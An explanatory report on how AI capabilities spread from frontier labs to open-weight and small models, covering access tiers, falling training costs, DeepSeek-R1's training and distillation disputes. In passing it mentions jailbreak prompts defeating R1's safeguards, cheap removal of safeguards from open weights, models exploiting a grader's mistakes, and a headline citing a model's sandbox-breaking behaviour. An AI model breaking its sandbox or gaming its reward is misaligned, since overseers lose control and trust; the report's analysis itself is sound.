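# How AI capabilities spread from frontier labs to small models and ordinary users

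## Who can use which AI models, and what counts as diffusion

A few companies with very large computing budgets build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and their own staff are usually the first to use them. Other people get the same abilities later, in a weaker form, or for a fee, and may never get some of them. Diffusion is the spread of an ability to people who could not use it when it first appeared. The speed of diffusion matters most when the ability can do damage. The best-documented example is the ability to find and exploit flaws in software.

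On 5 December 2026, five people looking for the best model they could use might have ended up with five different ones. A researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI, two leading American developers, had access to unreleased models. Someone at a security firm that had passed Anthropic's vetting could use Claude Mythos 5.2, and a paying subscriber to Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2. Someone with a free ChatGPT account had GPT-6 Luna. A hobbyist with a gaming PC could download Qwen4-35B-A3B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had put online the day before, as Hermes reported in *Fits On A Second-Hand Graphics Card* (2026).

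### Some vocabulary

A model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the weights determine how much each part of the input counts towards the output. Two models with the same structure can behave very differently if their weights differ. People usually call weights parameters when counting them, so the "35B" in the name of Alibaba's model means it has 35 billion parameters.

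The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through a service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and change it. "Open source" has traditionally meant more than publishing the weights. Özcan and colleagues point out that many developers who publish weights keep back the training data or the code, and without those nobody can rebuild the model from scratch.

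Training sets the model's parameters. In the first stage, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and sound. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The next stage, post-training, takes less computing power but a lot of human labour. One common method, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good outputs (a program that runs, a sum that comes out right) and penalises bad ones.

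Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Companies charge per million tokens, which is very roughly the length of eight novels. People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. Developers can train a model to do well on a benchmark's tasks without improving it as much at other work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that small open models are especially prone to this, so their scores may overstate their abilities.

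In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working program or input that uses the flaw to get in. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it are different skills, so a model may be good at one and poor at the other.

### Six levels of availability

Access to AI models ranges from the developer's own staff to strangers at home, and it makes sense to classify types of access by who decides whether a given person may use the model.

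Unreleased models are the most restricted. Only the developer's staff and a few invited testers can use them, and the public learns what they can do when the developer chooses to disclose it. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) announced, jointly with OpenAI, that while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. So for an undisclosed period, an ability existed that outsiders could not use or know about.

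Restricted access, the next category, requires the developer or a government to approve each user. The current example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is strong at finding software flaws. It rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 already public vulnerabilities in an Anthropic benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Security teams have to apply to Anthropic for access. An earlier programme of the same kind, Project Glasswing, grew from about 50 member organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-6 Cyber, which Atom Heart Magazine's *ChatGPT passa a GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) described as available only on approval.

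Paid public services are open to anyone with a bank card in a country where the company operates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model as available on all subscription plans from Pro upwards, and to developers at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the company's counterpart, GPT-6.2 Astra, as its frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at the time. Access also depends on which plan a customer pays for. In September 2026 OpenAI added a $500-a-month plan, which was the only Pro plan to include the fastest version of its best model at the time, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

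Free services come with a lesser model. When GPT-6 reached ChatGPT's ordinary chat window in October 2026, most subscribers got a version called Sol, while free accounts and the low-cost Go plan got Luna. Luna was the smallest model in the preceding GPT-5.6 family, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). Subscribers began moving to GPT-6.2 Sol on 23 November, but the announcement did not mention free or Go accounts, according to Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026).

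A developer that releases a large open-weight model gives up control of it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing laboratory, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, about two weeks after offering the model as a service. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 times that of Alibaba's small Qwen model. The licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells it as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign a separate agreement.

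Small models, at the far end, are also open-weight. They have roughly 40 billion parameters or fewer and run on one consumer graphics card. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranked Qwen3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B highest in this class shortly before Qwen4-35B-A3B arrived. In *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, Lasn (2026) ran three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop. Each passed between 80 and 84 of the 87 checks that all three completed. They handled routine jobs well, such as pulling data out of sentences or writing short functions. They did worse on precise work. The smallest version passed at most three of six checks on search patterns, and nine of twelve on arithmetic and logic.

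A model that is free to download can outperform a paid one on some tasks, so none of this ranks models by strength. In Moonshot's own testing, the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, while GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's best paid model, scored 58.2%.

### Four resources that separate the actors

The hobbyist lacks several things that the laboratory employee has, and they do not all spread in the same way.

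Computing power for training is the most expensive of them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But it is also the one that others no longer need once a developer publishes the weights, because they can use the model without repeating the training.

The cost of running a model is different because every user has to pay it. Kimi is free to download but expensive to run. Kimi K3, the version before K3.1 Pro, has the same 2.8 trillion parameters. It needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory even after compression, according to *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors*, a Bloomberg story in Business Standard. That is nearly forty times what Lasn's laptop has. AMD used eight of its own data-centre chips to run a single copy. The best gaming card cost under $2,500 when Epoch AI looked in August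 2025, but a model of Kimi's size will not fit on it.

Ordinary users cannot afford to run Kimi K3 privately, but they can rent access. Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* therefore goes too far in concluding that most consumers will never experience what the model can do. Moonshot sells K3.1 Pro through its own service at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A job that reads a million tokens and writes another million costs $12, compared with $48 on Claude Fable 5.2. Renting does leave a company in a position to watch or refuse, which hardly matters to most people but matters a good deal to someone planning a break-in. Even that person, though, needs only one host who does not look closely.

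Skill is harder to measure. Part of it is built into the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up its work and checks its results. GMI Cloud, a company that rents out AI hardware, says that changing the harness can move a model's coding score by 10 to 26 points. This is a vendor's imprecise figure, but if it is even roughly right, the harness can matter more than the 7.5-point gap between Kimi and GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench. The rest of the skill is knowing how to set up the model. Lasn tested the largest of the three Gemma models with its "thinking" mode, which makes the model write notes before it answers, off and then on. The model wrote ten working functions out of ten in 51 seconds with the mode off, but only five out of ten in 14 minutes with it on, so a user who left it on would have underestimated the model.

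Access also depends on permission, and Anthropic has run something close to a controlled experiment on its effect. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model at the same price. They differ in their filters. Fable's filters block penetration testing (trying to break into a system to check its defences) and exploit writing, and pass blocked security requests to an older, weaker model. A firm that passes the vetting gains an ability without any new training, hardware or skill.

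A developer can also grant permission for a particular use rather than to a particular user. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's large business customers may run Mythos 5.2 inside a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, even if they have not joined the vetting programme. Developers can withdraw permission too. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, then became unavailable for a time before Anthropic restored it.

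Developers cannot control who uses a model once its weights are published. Özcan and colleagues stress that people can copy the weights indefinitely and remove the built-in safeguards through further training at little cost. Licences offer limited protection. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway. As a precaution, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training material for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The released model still solves 81% of the problems on a security test called xdev-bench-hard, compared with 90.5% for a version without that restriction, according to Metro Libre.

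### Diffusion, adoption and harm

People often use "spread" to mean three things. Diffusion concerns what someone could do if they tried. Adoption is people using the capabilities available to them. Harm is damage that someone has suffered.

Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. In some countries more than half the population used them, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably under a tenth. Some people who don't use these systems lack a good internet connection or speak a language that the models handle badly, but many others could open a free chatbot today and have not done so.

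Two changes OpenAI made in 2026 illustrate the difference between adoption and diffusion. In August the company lifted the limit on text messages for free accounts, a push for adoption because it let people do more with the model they already had. In October it gave the same accounts a new model, GPT-6 Luna. Whatever Luna can do that its predecessor could not has diffused to all of those accounts, whether or not their owners use it. Download counts measure adoption, but they are easily mistaken for a measure of diffusion. Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, and took this as a sign of fast diffusion. But the models' abilities were available to anyone with suitable hardware from the day of release, however many people downloaded them.

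The usual measure of diffusion is the lag, the time between the first model to reach a given level and the first model of another kind to match it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trail closed ones by an average of four months in general ability, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

A short lag does not in itself harm anyone. The same abilities help people defend their systems, and Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability held by only 200 organisations barely helps the industry. Özcan and colleagues, writing in mid-2025, had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against being reassured by this because the weights will have spread long before any damage is visible. This is a good reason to measure ability directly, before anyone is harmed.

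In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users as an update. The model produced exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The test harmed no Firefox users. To cause harm, an attacker would have had to spend the same money and reach users before the update did.

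## GPT-3: how falling training costs let others reach the same level

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Free chatbots have long since surpassed it, but the way other developers matched it is unusually well documented. In 2022, Ben Cottier compared GPT-3 with eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, using public documents and the views of about 30 experts.

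DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google, had a better model within seven months. It finished the model, Gopher, in December 2020 but published nothing about it until December 2021. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held back its paper for nine months and OpenAI held back GPT-3's for four, both partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Outsiders would therefore have thought OpenAI's lead was longer than it was.

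Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful attempt to deliberately copy GPT-3. It was published in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, and scored about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks, which Cottier counted as equally good.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data. Cottier thinks they didn't know that a model like GPT-3 would be worth building until OpenAI published its work. He guesses that without the relevant papers, it would have taken about six months for someone else to discover a comparable model or the scaling laws behind it, with a range of one to eighteen months.

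The main obstacle for other developers was computing power, which cost about 16 times as much as salaries on a typical project. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but got only as far as a model with 20 billion parameters. Expertise was the second obstacle, though money could replace some of it. A developer with $2 million for computing needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had, whereas one with $10 million could afford mistakes and needed only about four people with some experience of large models.

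Publicity about GPT-3 helped the followers most. Donated computing power and free software for large training runs came next. OpenAI had also published GPT-3's training settings, which saved EleutherAI about a month. Cottier warns that many of these figures can be uncertain by a factor of ten.

### What GPT-3 and GPT-2 level cost, then and now

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million. Cottier's best guess is $12 million for the final training run and $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. For Meta's model, he estimates $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in total. Part of the saving came from Meta's chips, which were up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's.

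Pilz and colleagues also write that the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, but the original claim was more tentative. In *Mosaic LLMs*, Venigalla and Li estimated that training a model of "GPT-3 quality" would cost about $450,000, but they had not finished training it. They relied on a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla research, which had found that developers were making models too big and training them on too little text. By that formula, a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 610 billion tokens would need 65% less computing to match GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

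The finished model appeared in June 2023. According to Databricks' *MPT-30B*, it beat GPT-3 on six of nine measures using 60% as much computing. Training took just over a trillion tokens of text, more than planned. Mosaic's chief executive put the cost at $700,000 in VentureBeat's *MosaicML challenges OpenAI with its new open source language model*. The 2022 claim was therefore somewhat optimistic.

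Between GPT-3 and MPT-30B, the cost of training a model to GPT-3's level fell by a factor of about 1.8 a year if GPT-3 cost $4.6 million, or 2.5 a year if it cost $12 million. At those rates, reaching that level would cost between $30,000 and $85,000 by the end of 2026, though this extrapolates from only two data points.

The figures are firmer for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which cost about $43,000 to train. In January 2026 Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had beaten GPT-2's score in three hours on eight rented chips, for about $73. That means the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. By March, Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the open-source project behind that run, had cut the cost to $48, and the latest saving came from switching datasets. Karpathy compares using the resulting model to "talking to a kindergartener".

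### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions, from money into computing and from computing into performance:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

and therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Here i is the dollars a developer spends on computing for training, b is the number of calculations that money buys, and p is the finished model's performance on a direct measure, such as how well it predicts text. The function f_h stands for hardware price performance, which determines how many calculations a given sum buys. The function f_a stands for algorithmic efficiency, which determines how good a model those calculations produce, given enough data.

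The number of calculations per dollar on machine learning chips doubled about every two years. In image recognition, better methods also halved the computing needed to reach a fixed accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

If a developer spends the same amount next year as this year, the money will buy more calculations and each calculation will contribute more to performance, so performance will rise. This is the performance effect. If the developer only wants to match this year's performance, a smaller budget will be enough. This is the access effect. On a graph of performance against spending, both effects come from the same movement of the curve. The performance effect is its upward shift, and the access effect is its leftward shift.

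For example, suppose that training a model with a new ability costs $100 million at first, and that the cost falls threefold a year. It costs $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and $1.2 million after four. A developer with $1 million can afford it after about 4.2 years, when the cost has fallen a hundredfold. A hobbyist with $1,000 has to wait about 10.5 years.

But over those 4.2 years, the amount of effective training (computing adjusted for better methods) that the leader can buy for $100 million has also grown a hundredfold, so the small developer has only reached the leader's earlier level. A model at that level may be of little use to a company trying to sell the best chatbot, but it is more useful to an attacker, who only needs one good enough to break into a particular system. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use the time before others catch up to defend them,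 for instance by finding vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

### What changes the 4.2 years

Several things complicate this picture, and they do not all push the same way.

Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from further training and the others catch up. Pilz and colleagues make an exception for direct competition, such as algorithmic trading, where a tiny advantage can still win most of the money.

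Large developers also double their training spending every two years, according to an estimate cited by Pilz and colleagues. At that rate, the leader in the example would have about 430 times the original effective training after 4.2 years, instead of 100 times. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, which suggests even faster growth. This doesn't delay the developer with $1 million, whose wait depends only on how fast the cost of the original ability falls.

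Secrecy delays the spread of capabilities. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. If the small developer learned no new methods and gained only from cheaper chips, it would wait about 13 years to reach the same level. In practice, some methods leak and others get rediscovered. A developer can also use distillation, which means training on the outputs of a leader's model.

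When a developer releases a model's weights, others can use the model without waiting until they can train their own. Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get OPT-175B from Meta on request, far more than had trained a similar model. Anyone could download BLOOM, another model of that size. Running it for a day, long enough to generate 150 million words, cost about $240 in computing.

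### Do small developers get the same efficiency gains?

The example assumes that better methods help everyone equally. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, gives a widely cited estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of language performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the methods responsible and concluded that small developers had benefited much less.

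They first removed modern improvements from a small model, separately and together, and measured how much more computing it needed. In total, the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. Including published estimates for the improvements they could not test, the total reduction was still less than a factor of a hundred.

Next they compared two designs at a range of sizes: the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and the LSTM, which came before it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the largest budgets of 2023, they accounted for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and training text made up 88% of it (on a logarithmic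 scale, because the gains multiply).

GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so developers who later matched it could not repeat the biggest saving, which came from switching to that architecture. They did have better chips and the Chinchilla correction, which Cottier estimates cut the computing needed to reach GPT-3's level by about a factor of three. The 22,000-fold figure is therefore a bad guide to how quickly a new frontier ability will become cheap.

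Ho and colleagues looked for this kind of scale dependence in their data and judged it negligible. But they were fitting curves to historical models, and developers were scaling up throughout that period, so the effect of better methods is hard to separate from the effect of size. The controlled experiments are better evidence, although their largest model had only 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3.

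*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. If so, there may be many small-scale savings that few people have looked for. Contributors to *nanochat* look for such savings, and they cut its training time by a third in five weeks.

The argument holds only if the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing in models with billions of parameters, and if the methods developers have added since 2023, when the study ends, also favour large budgets. Reinforcement learning is the obvious method to test.

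### Do diminishing returns let small budgets catch up?

A paper from the same MIT group reached a more hopeful conclusion for small developers. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a standard formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting text:

L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

C is the effective compute used in training, A is a constant, and L₀ is the error that no amount of training removes. The exponent α is about 0.155, so ten times as much compute cuts the removable part of the error by only 30%.

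They then compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who also starts at $1,000 but spends about 3.6 times more each year. Both get the same improvements in hardware (1.4 times a year) and algorithms (2.8 times), or about 3.9 times a year combined. After t years the gap between them is

A × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−α) − (3.9^t × 3.6^t × C₀)^(−α)]

where C₀ is the computing they both started with. The gap grows at first, peaks after about 3.3 years, then shrinks as both developers run out of error to remove. By year ten the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the other developer, and the gap is less than half what it was at the peak.

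The figure of 2.8 for algorithms comes from Ho and colleagues, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes it for small budgets. Karpathy's GPT-2 runs support the doubt, because their cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year from all causes, rather than the 3.9 used in the formula. Using 2.5 instead moves the peak from 3.3 years to 4.4, so the small developer still catches up, but later.

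The evidence from real models is thin. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that cheap commercial models had been closing in on the best ones on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but "cheap" here refers to the price of using a model, not of training it. They call their data on training inconclusive, and the gap there looked constant or even growing. Supporting the argument would require a yearly record of the best model a fixed training budget could buy, showing that the gap to the frontier shrinks on tasks people care about. The argument would also have to hold for reinforcement learning, where models can go beyond imitating human text, and the three researchers say they are unsure that it does.

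Whether the gap closes can depend on which tasks are used to measure it. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that it eventually closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, provided the small developer's effective computing keeps growing exponentially. On a measure without a limit, it may never close. Suppose one model makes a mistake on 0.2% of steps and another on 0.1%. Their accuracy per step is nearly identical, but if a single mistake ruins the task, the first has an even chance of finishing a job of about 350 steps, and the second a job of about 690.

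Hacking involves both kinds of measure. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that much of the harm may come once a model can reliably help someone reproduce a software vulnerability, a fixed threshold that small developers would eventually reach. But the number of targets an attacker can hit, the speed of the attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders may have no upper limit, so developers with larger budgets could keep their advantage in those areas.

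## DeepSeek-R1: how a later developer reproduces a leader's abilities

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers, which makes it much better at mathematics and programming. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, published the weights of R1, which did about as well as o1 on several tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains how they trained it.

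R1 came out four months after o1 first appeared, but only about a month after the December version of o1 that DeepSeek compared it with. Closed developers may have been faster. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

### Reinforcement learning on answers a program can check

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, its own open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, which had been through the first stage of training but not the second. The team first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any examples of good reasoning. Each training step went like this:

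1. The training software picks 32 questions with known answers, such as competition mathematics problems or programming tasks that come with tests.
2. The model writes 16 answers to each question, including its working.
3. A program scores the answers. In mathematics it compares the final result with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code. The model also earns a reward for putting its working between the right markers.
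4. The software compares each answer with the others to the same question, then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on a quantity called the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 answers. Suppose four are right and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that question. So the developer needs questions that the model can solve some but not all of the time.

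An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the rewards. DeepSeek's method uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the computation needed to train a second model.

After 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had taught it to check its work, but its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. The programs checked only the result, so the model could reach it in any way. DeepSeek avoided using another AI model to judge the reasoning, because in long training runs a model tends to find answers that the judge wrongly rates highly.

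R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was poor at ordinary writing. To make R1, the team trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, then ran more reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. They used the resulting model to answer questions and kept about 600,000 correct answers. They added 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and trained V3-Base on all of it. A last round of reinforcement learning covered reasoning and general helpfulness.

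R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, against 79.2% for o1. It trailed o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%), and was well behind on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts (30.1% to 47.0%). The o1 scores are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from China. Questions from the 2024 AIME were already online when DeepSeek trained R1, so the 2025 AIME is a fairer test. R1 solved 75% of it and o1 solved 80%.

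### What DeepSeek published, and what the $294,000 leaves out

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models, along with code for running them. It also described its training settings and two methods that had failed. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the work for *Nature*, said in the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand". Guo and colleagues write that they are also releasing the training data, but their preprint has "xxx" where the web address should be.

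People who download R1 do not get the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. In the company's tests, prompts designed to defeat R1's safeguards drew unsafe responses 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it.

The cost of R1 became public in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper. DeepSeek counted 147,000 hours of chip time: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for preparing data and 41,000 for R1. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $294,000.

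This leaves out salaries, earlier experiments, and the base model, which cost about $6 million more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek had tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which did not get meaningfully better at the AIME, and had done a trial run on one with 30 billion. The experiments may well have cost more than the final run. Epoch AI finds that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

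Even so, the $294,000 figure is useful for understanding diffusion, because anyone with the chips and the skill could have downloaded V3-Base and started from there, without paying the $6 million. But DeepSeek's failed experiments suggest that this kind of training works less well on small models, which would make it less useful to developers who can't afford larger ones.

### Distillation into smaller models

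A cheaper option for those developers is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek did this with the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. For each reasoning question, the team had generated several answers, thrown away the wrong ones, and removed working that mixed languages or was hard to read. They then trained six open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, to reproduce the remaining text. Training took two or three passes through about 4.3 billion tokens and used no reinforcement learning.

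| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
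| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | not published | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. The 32-billion-parameter model scored about nine-tenths as high as R1 on the AIME with a twentieth as many parameters. The smaller size mainly reduces memory use rather than computation, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

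DeepSeek also compared copying with learning by trial and error. Guo and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, without using any of R1's outputs. It scored 47.0% on the AIME, against 72.6% for the version distilled from R1, and also scored lower on the other three tests. For a model of that size, copying worked better and needed far less computing power.

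Distillation seems to pass on problem-solving methods better than knowledge. The smallest model solved 83.9% of the MATH-500 problems but got only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Part of that gap arises because the two smallest Qwen models started as versions that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics. But Epoch AI sees a similar pattern in OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse than the full-sized ones at recalling facts. In its essay, Epoch AI guesses that no distilled model could be a hundred times smaller than the original and keep the same range of abilities.

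In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT had picked up its style much better than its abilities. This no longer holds as a general rule, because models trained on R1's outputs can solve AIME problems, which takes more than imitating style. The difference is probably in the training data, since R1's outputs contain the full working and DeepSeek had checked most of the answers before training on them. The older finding still seems about right for broad factual knowledge and for tasks where bad answers are hard to filter out.

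Distillation in the original sense requires the stronger model's probabilities for every possible next word, which outsiders usually cannot get. According to Epoch AI's essay, DeepSeek used these probabilities to train its small models, but the training procedure in DeepSeek's paper uses only text, which a customer of a closed model can also collect.

### What followers can copy

Epoch AI's essay examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power can keep up. A gap that size is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

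It is hard for a follower to invent better methods than the leader, because doing so requires experiments, which take computing power. DeepSeek's researchers have produced some good methods, but most of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of chips. Leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

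Copying published or half-published ideas is easier. After OpenAI showed that o1 was possible, several laboratories built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. But the leader can copy followers' ideas too, since OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers. Followers also have to train a new model to use what they have learned. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve.

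Distillation is different because it helps the follower much more than the leader. Epoch AI guesses, from thin evidence, that it reduces the computing needed to get close to a leader's general abilities by a factor of several, and by more for narrow abilities. If the reduction were threefold, a tenfold disadvantage in computing would shrink to a little over threefold. The follower would still have to do its own reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task. It also cannot distil a model that the leader keeps to itself.

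### The dispute over Chinese distillation

OpenAI suspected copying soon after R1 came out and investigated with its partner Microsoft, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee. Korea JoongAng Daily's *OpenAI claims China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling U.S. models* (2026) quotes the company's claim that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised their origin to get around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically.

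Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek had needed only 800,000 examples to make its six small models. MiniMax collected about sixteen times that number from Claude, Moonshot about four times, and DeepSeek less than a fifth. MiniMax also switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

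In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. In others, it asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. R1's method needs answers that a program can check, and no program can reliably grade an essay. A stronger model can do the grading instead, but the model being trained may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

Anthropic concluded that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. But its figures measure how much text the companies collected, not how much their models improved. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports limits on their access to chips.

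On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They call distillation "the critical core" of these companies' development work, and say the $5.6 million DeepSeek quoted for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained this way. Three weeks later OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

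The agencies' case is weak for the original R1. The models they say DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates, but it could not have used them for the original R1, which it released in January 2025.

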